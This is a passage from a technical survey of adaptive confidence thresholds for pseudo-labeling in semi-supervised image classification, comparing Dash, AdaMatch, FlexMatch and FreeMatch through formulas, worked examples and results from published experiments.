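| 1.01 | 4.85% | 4.39% |
| 1.1 | 4.76% | 4.28% |
| 1.2 | 4.99% | 4.11% |
| 1.3 | 4.82% | 4.31% |

They conclude that Dash isn't very sensitive to γ within this range, even though the range covers very different schedules. With γ at 1.01 and a starting limit of 1, the limit would still be about 0.33 at the end of training, equivalent to a probability of 0.72. With γ at 1.3, it would reach the floor after roughly 120 epochs. Both schedules gave nearly the same error, which agrees with FixMatch's cutoff ablation on CIFAR-10. Easy benchmarks with 25 or more labels per class can't show which schedule is better.

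Dash also has a convergence proof. The proof treats the unlabeled data as a mixture of good examples and bad ones, such as those with wrong labels, and shows that the expected loss on good examples falls along with the limit. This result depends on the assumption that, once the model is reasonably good, few bad examples have a loss below the average for good ones. Overconfidence violates this assumption, since a confident wrong prediction has a low loss against its own label. The proof also leaves out the difference between weak and strong augmentation.

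### AdaMatch: a cutoff relative to labeled data

Berthelot, Roelofs and colleagues (2021), in *AdaMatch*, let the model's behavior on labeled images set the cutoff:

cutoff = 0.9 · average confidence on the weakly augmented labeled images in the batch

If that average is 0.60, the cutoff is 0.54, and if it is 0.98, the cutoff is 0.88. The cutoff can never exceed 0.9. AdaMatch compares the cutoff with the unlabeled confidences after distribution alignment.

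Berthelot and colleagues wanted one setting to work across datasets, even though models are much more confident on some than on others. They designed the method mainly for domain adaptation, where the labeled and unlabeled images come from different sources. Their main test was DomainNet, which has images of 345 kinds of objects in six visual styles. A model might have labels for clipart and have to classify sketches. In an ablation over six pairs of styles, the full method averaged 26.3% accuracy. Removing the relative cutoff lowered this to 23.2%, and removing distribution alignment instead lowered it to 17.7%. As on CIFAR-100, correcting the balance between classes mattered more than the cutoff.

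The benefit may not carry over to ordinary semi-supervised learning, where AdaMatch performed about as well as FixMatch with distribution alignment on two of three benchmarks and better on the third. Berthelot and colleagues suggest that the relative cutoff helps more when the sets of labeled and unlabeled images differ. Very small labeled sets are another problem. A network can quickly memorize 40 labeled images, which pushes its average confidence on them toward 1 and the cutoff toward 0.9, however unsure it is about the unlabeled images.

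A low cutoff early in training also removes FixMatch's automatic curriculum. As a separate curriculum, AdaMatch raises the weight on the unlabeled loss smoothly from 0 to 1 over the first half of training. Berthelot and colleagues added this schedule to speed up training and didn't expect it to affect final accuracy much.

### Stricter and more lenient at the same time

Much of the disagreement between these schedules comes from using "threshold" for two different things. One is the value of the cutoff. The other is the share of data admitted, which depends on the cutoff and on the model's confidences together:

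quantity at time t = share of unlabeled examples with confidence ≥ τ(t)

A rising cutoff admits more data if confidences rise faster than it does. Suppose a cutoff of 0.90 initially admits half of the eight-item batch. Further training then raises the confidences to 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.60, while the cutoff rises to 0.93. It now admits six items, or 75%.

| Method | Cutoff | Share admitted |
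|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | Constant | Grows with the model's confidence |
| Curriculum Labeling | Follows the ranking and excludes nothing in the last round | Grows from 20% to 100% |
| Dash | Tightens to a probability of 0.95 | 100% for 10 epochs, then depends on the losses |
| AdaMatch | Rises with confidence on labeled images, up to 0.9 | Depends on how far confidence on unlabeled images keeps pace |

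The same ambiguity explains why *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes Curriculum Labeling as having a "steadily increasing threshold". The percentage of predictions admitted does increase, but the percentile used as the cutoff falls from the 80th to zero. Kage and colleagues describe the method as taking a growing share of the most confident predictions until it has used them all. *ASPER* (2023), which extracts names and relations from text, cites Curriculum Labeling as the precedent for its own cutoff, which decreases to zero. The confidence at the cutoff may rise between two middle rounds, as in the example above, but it cannot keep rising until the end, because the final round rejects nothing.

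### Caution first or coverage first

The argument for starting cautiously is that a model's early labels are its worst and later training builds on them. *PTCL* (2025), which presents a method for networks whose connections change over time, argues that a model that labels the easy examples correctly first has a more reliable dataset for learning the hard ones.

Chen and Zhu (2025), in *TSE-Net*, apply the idea to estimating the height of buildings and trees from a single aerial or satellite image. A teacher network labels every pixel with a height, and a student learns from the labels in which the teacher is most confident. The method ranks the pixels in a batch from 0 to 1 by confidence and keeps those above a rank cutoff r, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a constant factor λ:

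r(t+1) = max(λ · r(t), 0.5)

The student thus begins with no pseudo-labels and ends with the top half. Unlike Curriculum Labeling, TSE-Net never uses the rest. On aerial images of the German town of Vaihingen, with 1% of the training images labeled, these were the errors in meters:

| Training | All pixels | Cars | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 3.74 | 1.62 | 4.21 |
| TSE-Net without the changing cutoff | 3.70 | 6.22 | 3.53 |
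| TSE-Net | 3.45 | 1.91 | 3.62 |

Removing the schedule eliminated most of the overall gain from the unlabeled images. Error was much larger on cars but slightly smaller on trees. This is good evidence for caution in height estimation, but the case for caution may be weaker in classification. Chen and Zhu argue that filtering matters more when a model predicts a continuous value, because a choice among a few classes tolerates some error in the teacher's output.

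There is also a case for starting with a lenient cutoff. Early in training, a strict cutoff discards nearly all the pseudo-labels, and those it keeps are mostly from the classes that the model happened to learn first. A lenient cutoff admits more labels from the other classes, and it can be tightened once the model is confident enough for a high cutoff to separate good labels from bad. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, Xu and colleagues found that Dash initially used many more wrong labels than FixMatch, but fewer after several epochs, while also using more correct ones. FlexMatch also has an initial phase in which its cutoffs rise from zero, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that this phase improved accuracy by about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and 1 point on CIFAR-100 with 400. They also found that never letting the cutoff fall below 0.5 helped slightly, so starting from zero was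 probably too lenient.

Both approaches may work because they differ in how long a wrong label lasts. Curriculum Labeling trains a model for a whole round on the labels it has accepted, so an early mistake can do harm for many epochs. Dash recomputes its labels at every step, so a mistake can disappear as soon as the model improves. If so, it makes sense to start cautiously when training in rounds and to accept more labels early when relabeling continuously.

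None of these experiments isolates the effect of the cutoff's direction of change, because Dash compares against a fixed cutoff and TSE-Net against no schedule. The FreeMatch paper comes closer, with a theoretical argument for rising cutoffs and an ablation that compares several of these rules.

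## FlexMatch: a lower cutoff for classes the model has not yet learned

FlexMatch gives each class its own cutoff, which is low while the model makes few confident predictions of that class and rises toward 0.95 as it makes more. Zhang and colleagues designed the cutoffs to reflect how well the model has learned each class, which class-balanced self-training ignores. They left the rest of FixMatch's training step unchanged.

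### From class accuracy to a count

Their starting point was an ideal rule:

cutoff(c) = accuracy(c) · τ

With τ at 0.95, a class that the model recognizes 60% of the time would get a cutoff of 0.57. But measuring accuracy would use up scarce labels for validation, and repeating it at every step would slow training considerably.

Whether a lower cutoff helps the classes the model has learned least depends on the kind of mistake the model makes. If the model misses most birds but is usually right when it predicts "bird", a high cutoff discards good labels from a class that needs them. If it also predicts "bird" for planes and frogs, a lower cutoff lets those errors in. Accuracy on images of birds doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it doesn't count planes and frogs labeled as birds.

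In place of accuracy, FlexMatch uses a count:

count(c) = number of unlabeled examples with predicted class c and confidence above τ

To keep this count, FlexMatch stores the class of each unlabeled image's latest prediction above τ, or "unused" if there has been none. If the model later becomes less confident about an image, the image still counts toward its old class until a prediction above τ moves it to another. FixMatch already makes these predictions, so the extra computation is negligible.

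Dividing by the largest count turns the counts into numbers from 0 to 1:

β(c) = count(c) / largest count of any class

The best-learned class has a β of 1 and keeps the full cutoff τ. Early in training, however, the counts are tiny, and the model may assign most images to one class merely because of its random starting parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a warm-up by changing the denominator:

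β(c) = count(c) / max(largest count, number of unused images)

Suppose the model has made confident predictions for 300 of 10,000 items, 200 of them as A, 80 as B and 20 as C. Multiplying τ by the first version of β would give cutoffs of 0.95, 0.38 and 0.095, which are strict only for A. With the warm-up, the denominator is 9,700, so every cutoff is below 0.02 and every pseudo-label passes.

The warm-up ends when the largest class outnumbers the unused images, which can take a long time when there are many classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so if no class receives many more predictions than that, the warm-up continues until about 99% of the images have had a confident prediction. Until then, all the cutoffs are lower than the counts alone would make them.

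The last step bends the relation between β and the cutoff:

cutoff(c) = τ · β(c) / (2 − β(c))

This function is convex, so it rises faster as β grows. Its slope, before multiplying by τ, increases from 0.5 at β = 0 to 2 at β = 1. Zhang and colleagues chose it because β varies a lot early in training, when the cutoffs should react little, and changes only slightly once the model has learned a class.

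### A worked example

Suppose that, later in training, the model has confidently assigned 3,200 of the 10,000 items to A, 2,400 to B and 1,600 to C. That leaves 2,800 unused, fewer than the 3,200 assigned to A, so the warm-up is over.

| Class | Count | β | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,200 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| B | 2,400 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| C | 1,600 | 0.50 | 0.317 |

On the eight-item batch, these cutoffs keep seven labels, six of them correct, for a quantity of 0.875 and a quality of 0.86. FixMatch kept three, all labeled A. A global cutoff of 0.60 gives the same quantity and quality as FlexMatch, but the wrong label it keeps is an A at 0.78, while the one FlexMatch keeps is a C at 0.48. FlexMatch rejects the wrong A and keeps the correct B at 0.70, which no global cutoff can do.

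The cutoff of 0.317 for C could not have removed any mistakes, because with three classes the largest probability is never below 1/3. In a three-class problem, a class's cutoff removes nothing once its count falls below about 52% of the largest count. This threshold is about 19% with ten classes and about 2% with 100.

### Which parts matter

Zhang and colleagues tested five values of τ on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. Error was lowest at around 0.95 and rose at both higher and lower values. τ is harder to interpret here than in FixMatch because it both caps the cutoffs and determines which predictions count as evidence of learning.

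They also compared three mappings from β to the cutoff. Applied to the worked example, the mappings give these results:

| Mapping | Cutoff for B | Cutoff for C | Labels kept | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave, ln(1 + β) / ln 2 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 5 | 5 |
| Linear, β | 0.71 | 0.48 | 6 | 5 |
| Convex, β / (2 − β) | 0.57 | 0.32 | 7 | 6 |

In their experiment, the convex mapping had the lowest error and the concave one the highest. The convex mapping also gives the lowest cutoff at every β between 0 and 1, which suggests that FlexMatch gains from admitting more labels, at least on CIFAR-10. The warm-up lowers the cutoffs further and also helped, but so did the floor of 0.5, so the cutoffs can be too low. In the eight-item batch, that floor would exclude the wrong C and leave six labels, all correct. Zhang and colleagues left the floor out of FlexMatch to avoid adding another setting.

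FlexMatch's clearest advantage is speed. After 200,000 steps on CIFAR-10, FlexMatch had reached 94.29% accuracy, while FixMatch had reached 56.35% and still performed poorly on half of the classes. FixMatch did not reach 94.29% even after a million steps. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, FlexMatch beat FixMatch's final result after 50,000 steps.

FlexMatch also began to get worse after about 800,000 steps on CIFAR-100, probably from overfitting, as FixMatch did after 900,000. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues report the lowest error at any checkpoint as their main result. Someone training a real model has no large labeled test set to find that checkpoint with. The appendix also gives the median error over the last 20 checkpoints. By that measure, FlexMatch still had much lower error than FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels (5.19% against 7.99%), but slightly higher error with 250 (5.33%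 against 5.12%).

### Is the gain only class balancing?

FlexMatch evens out the number of images from each class that enter the unlabeled loss. A simpler way to do something similar is to push the model toward predicting every class equally often. Zhang and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty to FixMatch:

penalty = Σ (1/K) · log[(1/K) / p(c)], summed over the K classes

Here p(c) is the average probability of class c over the batch. The penalty is zero when the averages are equal and grows as the predictions concentrate on a few classes. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, adding the penalty reduced FixMatch's error from 7.47% to 7.16%, a change about as large as the variation between runs. FlexMatch's error was 4.97%.

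This penalty does not reproduce FlexMatch's gain. The test doesn't rule out class balancing as the explanation, because Zhang and colleagues report only one result and no search for a better weight on the penalty. Other ways of balancing lower the error much more. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, distribution alignment brought the error of Sohn and colleagues' FixMatch close to FlexMatch's 39.94%, though the two results come from different code.

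Explicitly balancing pseudo-labels between classes can still improve accuracy when FlexMatch sets the cutoffs. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) used pseudo-labeled photographs of faces to improve a gender classifier, with and without this balancing. Balancing raised accuracy from 79.18% to 83.36% with FlexMatch and from 75.73% to 79.81% with FixMatch. The gain was about four points in both cases, so FlexMatch's cutoffs did not make the balancing step redundant.

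### When a class is rare, not hard

The count mixes several things together:

count(c) = (examples of class c) · (share of them that the model confidently recognizes) + (other examples that it confidently mistakes for c)

Only the share in the middle measures learning. Zhang and colleagues say the count can stand in for that share when the unlabeled data contain about the same number of examples of each class.

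Without that balance, the rule can remove the filter from a class that the model has learned perfectly. If the data contain 5,000 As, 4,000 Bs and 1,000 Cs, and the model labels them all correctly with high confidence, every cutoff should be 0.95. FlexMatch instead sets the cutoff at 0.95 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.11 for C, so any later item that the model mistakes for a C will pass.

SVHN, the collection of house-number digits, has unequal classes, and there FlexMatch does worse than the method it was meant to improve:

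| SVHN labels | FixMatch error | FlexMatch error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.81 ± 1.18% | 8.19 ± 3.20% |
| 250 | 2.02 ± 0.02% | 6.59 ± 2.29% |
| 1,000 | 1.96 ± 0.03% | 6.72 ± 0.30% |

These errors are from the best checkpoint. Over the last 20 checkpoints with 1,000 labels, the median error was 12.90% for FlexMatch and 2.06% for FixMatch, so FlexMatch's model had become much worse by the end of training.

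Zhang and colleagues think the imbalance is probably the cause. The rarer digits never reach a β near 1, even after the model has learned them, so their cutoffs stay low and wrong labels keep entering the loss. They cite large fluctuations in the loss for those classes. They also say a fixed cutoff of 0.95 does little harm on SVHN, because digits are easy and the model soon becomes confident about nearly all of them.

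FlexMatch did no better with 1,000 labels than with 250, which fits this account. But Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with balanced digits, and another of their results complicates the explanation. When they added the same class-wise rule to UDA, with an upper limit of 0.8, the error with 1,000 labels rose only from 1.89% to 2.02%, even though the digits were just as unbalanced and the cutoffs were lower. UDA's sharpened targets, however, keep some of the uncertainty in a prediction. Low cutoffs may therefore do the most damage when every label that passes is treated as certain, though no experiment here isolates that effect.

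Class imbalance is normal in 3D data, such as object scans. In *Class-Level Confidence Based 3D Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2022) give the example of ModelNet40, a set of 3D models with 563 airplanes but only 59 bowls. They compared FixMatch and FlexMatch on ModelNet40 and on ScanObjectNN, a set of scans of real objects, with three label budgets for each. FlexMatch had higher overall accuracy in five of the six comparisons. But its mean class accuracy, which counts every class equally, was lower in five of the six, even though FlexMatch relaxes the cutoff to help weak classes.

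Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger deficit on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the examples. In *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, they removed images from CIFAR-10 until the largest class was 50, 100 or 150 times the size of the smallest. Their comparison includes Adsh, which also sets class-wise cutoffs but, according to *MTSSL* (2026), does so to encourage class-balanced predictions. The table gives mean class accuracy.

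| Largest class / smallest class | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FixMatch with Adsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.2% | 72.6% | 83.4% |
| 100 | 71.5% | 67.7% | 76.5% |
| 150 | 68.4% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Class-wise cutoffs can evidently work on unbalanced data, so FlexMatch's problem seems to be how it sets them. But Cheng and colleagues mark the FlexMatch results as their own implementation and not the other two columns, so differences in code may account for part of the gap. In their implementation, FreeMatch, which uses average confidence instead of a count, did about as badly as FlexMatch. Either the code matters a lot, or replacing the count is not enough when the imbalance is this severe.

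### Replacing or correcting the count

Chen and colleagues kept FlexMatch's convex mapping but applied it to the average confidence of the examples assigned to each class:

cutoff(c) = P(c) / (2 − P(c)), kept between 1 − τ and τ

P(c) is that average, and τ is 0.8, so the cutoffs stay between 0.2 and 0.8. In the eight-item batch, the averages are 0.925 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.55 for C, which give cutoffs of 0.80, 0.67 and 0.38. These cutoffs keep the same seven labels as FlexMatch. If there were a tenth as many Cs with the same confidences, C's cutoff would stay the same, unlike in FlexMatch.

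The average also handles a second weakness of the count. Chen and Li (2024), in *DyConfidMatch*, an extension of this method, note that networks for 3D data are less confident in general, and that for some classes they never reach a high τ. FlexMatch then counts almost nothing for such a class and drops its cutoff to nearly zero, even if the model ranks the examples well. Chen and Li also make the upper limit depend on the model's overall confidence. (The formula they print lowers the limit as confidence rises, which may be a misprint.)

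With 10% of ModelNet40 labeled, replacing FixMatch's cutoff with the new cutoff raised mean class accuracy from 79.4% to 81.7%, while FlexMatch reached 78.7%. With 5% of ScanObjectNN labeled, the figures were 52.4% for FixMatch, 62.5% for the new cutoff and 57.2% for FlexMatch. Part of the gain may come from the floor of 0.2, which FlexMatch lacks. Average confidence has its own weakness, because an overconfident model gets a high average for a class it labels badly.

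In image segmentation, the count is of pixels, and a small object may cover a tiny part of every image. *MetaSSL* (2025), which segments medical scans, finds that FlexMatch's ratio then gives the minority classes extremely low cutoffs and produces poor labels.

Guo, Huang and Li (2026), in *When Noise Meets Long-Tail*, go further and argue that no cutoff based only on the model's confidence on unlabeled data can distinguish learning from over-prediction. A class may have many confident predictions because the model has learned it or because the model assigns it to everything. Their rule for segmentation brings in the labeled data twice:

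cutoff(c) = τ₀ − 0.1 · (1 − accuracy on labeled data) + 0.05 · (predicted frequency / labeled frequency − 1)

The accuracy term uses each class's accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues had considered ideal but given up, and measures it on the labeled training images instead of a held-out set. The frequency term raises the cutoff for a class that makes up a larger share of the predictions than of the labels. With τ₀ at 0.95, a class with 60% accuracy that appears in the predictions half as often as in the labels gets a cutoff of 0.95 − 0.04 − 0.025, or 0.885. Together, the two terms can lower a cutoff by at most 0.15, whereas FlexMatch can lower it to zero. The cutoff stays at τ₀ for a rare class that the model has learned perfectly and predicts at the right rate.

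Guo and colleagues tested each term alone and then both together. Recall is the share of rare-class pixels that the model finds, and precision is the share of its rare-class predictions that are correct.

| Cutoff | Recall, rare classes | Precision, rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 62.50% | 77.62% |
| With the accuracy term | 77.11% | 79.20% |
| With the frequency term | 76.29% | 79.67% |
| With both | 86.40% | 84.00% |

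Precision and recall both rose here, although lowering a cutoff usually raises recall and reduces precision. The experiment compared the correction with a fixed cutoff, not with FlexMatch's count, so it shows that the correction works but not how much worse the count would have been. The accuracy term, like AdaMatch's cutoff, can be unreliable because a model can memorize a small labeled set.

The frequency term needs labeled data whose class frequencies match those of the unlabeled data. The usual 40-label SVHN benchmark violates this because it has four labels for every digit, while some digits are more common than others in the unlabeled data. A digit that makes up 15% of the unlabeled images but 10% of the labels would appear to be over-predicted by half, even if every prediction were right. *Keep It on a Leash* (2025) finds the same dependence in several methods for long-tailed data,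 which must know the unlabeled class frequencies in advance. It also reports that another method estimates these frequencies poorly when they differ greatly from the labeled ones. According to *Beyond Distribution Estimation* (2026), failing to capture the unlabeled class frequencies biases the pseudo-labels.

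## FreeMatch: cutoffs computed from the model's own average confidence

FlexMatch starts from a preset cutoff of 0.95 and scales it down for each class. FreeMatch instead uses the model's average confidence on unlabeled data as its global cutoff, and lowers it for classes that the model predicts less often. In *FreeMatch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that a cutoff should follow the model's learning status, and motivate this with a small mathematical example.

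### Two overlapping classes

In the example, each data point is a single number, x. Half of the points belong to a negative class, normally distributed around a mean μ₁, and half to a positive class around a higher mean μ₂. The standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ measure how widely each class spreads. The classifier gives the positive class this probability:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β · (x − midpoint)])

The midpoint lies halfway between the two means, and β sets how steeply the probability rises around it. Wang and colleagues use β to represent learning status and expect it to grow as the model becomes more confident.

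A point gets a positive pseudo-label if s(x) is above τ, a negative one if s(x) is below 1 − τ, and none otherwise. The cutoff therefore discards every point within a distance g of the midpoint:

g = (1/β) · log[τ / (1 − τ)]

A higher cutoff widens this band and a steeper classifier narrows it. If d is the distance from either mean to the midpoint, Theorem 2.1 of the paper gives the share of points that receive each label:

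positive share = ½ · Φ((d − g)/σ₂) + ½ · Φ((−d − g)/σ₁)

negative share = ½ · Φ((d − g)/σ₁) + ½ · Φ((−d − g)/σ₂)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In each line, the quantity is the sum of two shares, the first from correct labels and the second from wrong ones.

Setting d, σ₁ and σ₂ to 1 gives these values for a fixed cutoff of 0.95 and for a cutoff equal to the average confidence:

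| β | Quantity at 0.95 | Quality at 0.95 | Average confidence | Quantity at the average | Quality at the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 99.8% | 0.74 | 51% | 96% |
| 2 | 33% | 98% | 0.84 | 60% | 94% |
| 4 | 65% | 94% | 0.92 | 71% | 92% |
| 10 | 86% | 89% | 0.97 | 84% | 89% |

While β is small, a cutoff of 0.95 discards almost all of the points. A cutoff fixed at 0.74 would keep half of them at first but 95% by the time β reached 10, and quality would fall from 96% to 86%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the cutoff should start low and rise with β, ideally keeping the quantity of pseudo-labels stable. Using the model's average confidence as the cutoff only partly achieves this. The cutoff rises from 0.74 to 0.97, but the share of points it keeps still grows because their confidences rise faster.

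Quantity also depends on how much the classes overlap. Halving d to 0.5, with β at 2 and the cutoff at 0.95, cuts the quantity from 33% to 19%. Wang and colleagues infer that a moderate cutoff is needed for classes that are hard to tell apart, or too few of their examples will pass. But halving d also lowers quality, from 98% to 87%, and the theorem doesn't show that the extra labels from a moderate cutoff would help more than their errors would hurt.

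If one class is more spread out than the other, the two receive unequal numbers of pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues write that a larger τ makes this imbalance worse, but that holds only for high cutoffs. With standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, d at 1 and β at 2, a cutoff of 0.73 assigns 45% of all examples to the narrow class and 35% to the wide one. At 0.88 the shares are about equal, and at 0.95 they are 9% for the narrow class and 16% for the wide one. A separate cutoff for each class could correct the imbalance in either direction.

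### What the example leaves out

The classifier's boundary is always at the midpoint, which is the best place for it when both classes have the same spread. Accuracy over all points is therefore 84% in every row of the table, and β changes only the model's confidence. The classifier is calibrated when β is 2 and overconfident when β is higher. If β represents learning, the example covers only learning that raises confidence without correcting mistakes.

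The example also leaves out feedback from wrong labels, because its boundary stays fixed no matter which labels pass the cutoff. Cheng and colleagues traced this feedback in a network trained on handwritten digits. They measured how updates on a labeled and an unlabeled image of a 0 changed the network's prediction for a 4. When the pseudo-label was wrong, small effects added up over many steps and lowered the probability of the correct class. With unbalanced classes, the network drifted toward predicting the largest class for every digit. The theorem gives the number of labels that pass a cutoff, but it cannot show which cutoff trains the best classifier.

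### The global cutoff

FreeMatch updates its global cutoff at every step:

τ(t) = λ · τ(t − 1) + (1 − λ) · average confidence on the unlabeled batch

This is a moving average, so the method doesn't have to process the whole unlabeled dataset at each step. The cutoff starts at 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so almost every pseudo-label passes at first. With λ at 0.999, the cutoff then lags the model's confidence by several hundred steps. The exact value of λ matters little, since the error on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels stayed between 4.90% and 5.03% for values from 0.9 to 0.9999.

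When the cutoff is the average confidence, the share of labels kept depends on how confidence is distributed, whereas a percentile cutoff would keep a fixed share. If 95 of 100 images have a confidence of 0.99 and the other five have 0.50, the average is about 0.97 and 95% of the images pass. If confidence is spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.99, about half pass.

### The class-wise factor

FreeMatch also keeps a moving average p(c) of the probability that the model gives to each class c, taken over all unlabeled images. The final cutoff is

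cutoff(c) = τ(t) · p(c) / largest p of any class

The class with the highest average probability gets the full global cutoff, and the other classes get proportionally lower ones. This average, p(c), includes uncertain predictions, so FreeMatch doesn't need the preset confidence level that FlexMatch uses to decide which predictions count as evidence of learning.

In the eight-item batch, the average confidence is 0.80. Suppose the average class probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the moving averages have reached these values.

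| Class | Average probability | Factor | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

These cutoffs keep the same seven labels that FlexMatch kept in the earlier example, six of them correct. The global cutoff alone would keep four labels, all correct, but none of them a C. As in FlexMatch, the cutoff for C cannot reject anything because it is below 1/3.

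The two methods can differ more on real data. On STL-10 with 40 labels, Wang and colleagues found that FlexMatch gave two classes the full cutoff of 0.95 even though the model confused them with other classes. For four classes that the model confused with one another, FreeMatch was stricter, with an average cutoff of 0.87 compared with FlexMatch's 0.84.

But the average probability of a class still depends on how common the class is. In the earlier example with 5,000 As, 4,000 Bs and 1,000 Cs, a model that labels everything correctly and confidently has factors of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, so a global cutoff of 0.98 gives C a cutoff of about 0.20. Cheng and colleagues write that FreeMatch implicitly assumes balanced classes, and in their long-tailed tests it did much worse than FixMatch. Wang and colleagues found that FreeMatch did better on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was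 150 times the size of its smallest, with an error rate of 28.8%, compared with 29.5% for FlexMatch and 31.2% for FixMatch. The experiments used different code and training settings, and neither paper explains the conflict.

### The fairness term

With very few labels, a model can start by predicting only some of the classes, and cutoffs based on its predictions then reflect that bias. FreeMatch adds a term to the loss that encourages varied predictions. It compares two lists with one number per class:

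target(c) = p(c) / h(c), rescaled to add up to 1

batch(c) = p′(c) / h′(c), rescaled to add up to 1

fairness term = H(target, batch)

Here h(c) is a moving average of the share of pseudo-labels assigned to class c. The symbols p′ and h′ are the average probabilities and label shares for the strongly augmented images that passed the cutoff in the current batch. Dividing by the label shares adjusts for batches that contain many images of one class. In the eight-item batch, the label shares are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, so the ratios are 1, 1.2 and 0.8, which normalize to a target of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. A plain fairness penalty would set the target to 1/3 for each class.

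Wang and colleagues multiply the term by 0.01 or 0.05 and add it to the labeled and unlabeled losses. They write the term with a minus sign, so minimizing it would push the two lists apart. Their description implies that training should bring the lists closer together, and *MTSSL*, which reuses the term, omits the minus sign.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with one label per class, averaging three runs:

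| Fairness method | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 10.37 ± 7.70% |
| Equal class frequencies | 9.57 ± 6.67% |
| Equal frequencies, adjusted for label shares | 12.07 ± 5.23% |
| Distribution alignment from ReMixMatch | 11.06 ± 8.21% |
| Distribution alignment from AdaMatch | 32.94 ± 1.83% |
| FreeMatch's term | 8.07 ± 4.24% |

Only AdaMatch's alignment, which takes its target frequencies from predictions on just ten labeled images, clearly differs from the rest. The other differences are smaller than the variation between runs. With 40 labels, the term barely changed the error, which was 4.90% with it and 4.92% without it.

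### Eight rules on the same task

Wang and colleagues compared eight rules, all without the fairness term, on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels to separate the effect of the global cutoff from that of the class-wise factor.

| Rule | Error |
|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 0.95 (FixMatch) | 7.47 ± 0.28% |
| 0.95 with FlexMatch's class-wise factor (FlexMatch) | 4.97 ± 0.06% |
| 0.95 with FreeMatch's class-wise factor | 5.13 ± 0.03% |
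| FreeMatch's global cutoff alone | 6.06 ± 0.65% |
| FreeMatch's global cutoff with FlexMatch's factor | 8.40 ± 2.49% |
| AdaMatch's cutoff, relative to labeled data | 6.09 ± 0.65% |
| Fixed sampling rate (class-balanced self-training) | 16.65 ± 2.90% |
| FreeMatch's global cutoff and class-wise factor | 4.92 ± 0.04% |

Most of the improvement over FixMatch comes from varying the cutoff by class. Adding FreeMatch's class-wise factor to a fixed cutoff lowers the error by 2.34 points, whereas replacing the fixed cutoff with the adaptive global one lowers it by 1.41. With the class-wise factor already included, making the global cutoff adaptive lowers the error by only another 0.21 points, and the full rule performs about the same as FlexMatch. On this task, FreeMatch's main advantage over FlexMatch is that it doesn't need a hand-picked cutoff of 0.95.

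AdaMatch measures average confidence on the labeled images in each batch, while FreeMatch measures it on unlabeled images over many batches. This difference seems to matter little here, since their global cutoffs gave nearly identical errors.

Combining FreeMatch's global cutoff with FlexMatch's factor gave worse results than a fixed cutoff, and the results varied much more between runs. Wang and colleagues infer that FlexMatch's factor may be unstable. But the same factor gave steady results with a cutoff of 0.95, so the combination is a more likely cause. FlexMatch's count of confident predictions needs a strict standard, and its convex mapping then lowers the cutoffs sharply. If the global cutoff is already low, they may become too lenient.

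The fixed sampling rate did worst. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the share of labels kept should change during training. That explanation fits their theory only loosely, since under the theory the share should stay stable. Another possible reason is that a fixed rate doesn't depend on how good the labels are.

The experiment compares the rules on equal terms, but it uses only one easy dataset, runs each rule three times, and selects the best checkpoint by test accuracy. It also uses very few labels, which makes the cutoff more important. In a separate test on the same task, FixMatch's error was 8.01% with a cutoff of 0.98, but 15.61% with 0.75 and 16.29% with 0.50. With 250 labels, Sohn and colleagues found almost no difference between 0.75 and 0.95.

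*MTSSL* (2026) uses the same two-Gaussian model to argue that very different cutoffs can produce the same unlabeled loss, because a lower cutoff admits more correct labels along with more wrong ones. It therefore adjusts the cutoff τ by gradient descent, like the model's other parameters. Raising τ always lowers the unlabeled loss because fewer examples count, so without a penalty on high cutoffs, τ rises above 1 and no examples pass.

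On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, cutoffs that followed very different paths gave almost overlapping accuracy curves. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, replacing FreeMatch's global cutoff with a learned cutoff raised accuracy from 62.02% to 63.14%. The 62.02% figure matches the published FreeMatch result exactly, so the comparison may not come from new runs. The cutoff still matters when it starts low, because starting τ at 0.3 instead of 0.6 let in more wrong labels early in training, and the resulting misclassifications got worse later.

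### The exception for house numbers

On SVHN, Wang and colleagues found that a low cutoff early in training made it harder for the model to group the unlabeled digits. They therefore restricted FreeMatch's cutoffs to between 0.90 and 0.95 and first trained the model on the labeled images alone for 2,048 steps.

With these changes, FreeMatch's error with 40 labels was 1.97%, compared with 3.81% for FixMatch and 8.19% for FlexMatch. The result is weak evidence about adaptive cutoffs, because a range of 0.90 to 0.95 is close to FixMatch's fixed value and lets the cutoffs differ very little between classes. The initial training on labels may explain much of the gain over FixMatch, since Dash, which had the same initial phase in these experiments, reached 2.19%. With 1,000 labels, FreeMatch and FixMatch both had an error of 1.96%.

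The exception also weakens the case for always starting with a lenient cutoff. Wang and colleagues don't say how to tell in advance which datasets need the narrower range, so a user would have to test with labeled data.

### Does average confidence measure learning?

Wang and colleagues base their cutoff on the premise that the confidence of a "well-calibrated model" indicates how much it has learned. In an uncalibrated model, average confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same, as in the two-Gaussian example.

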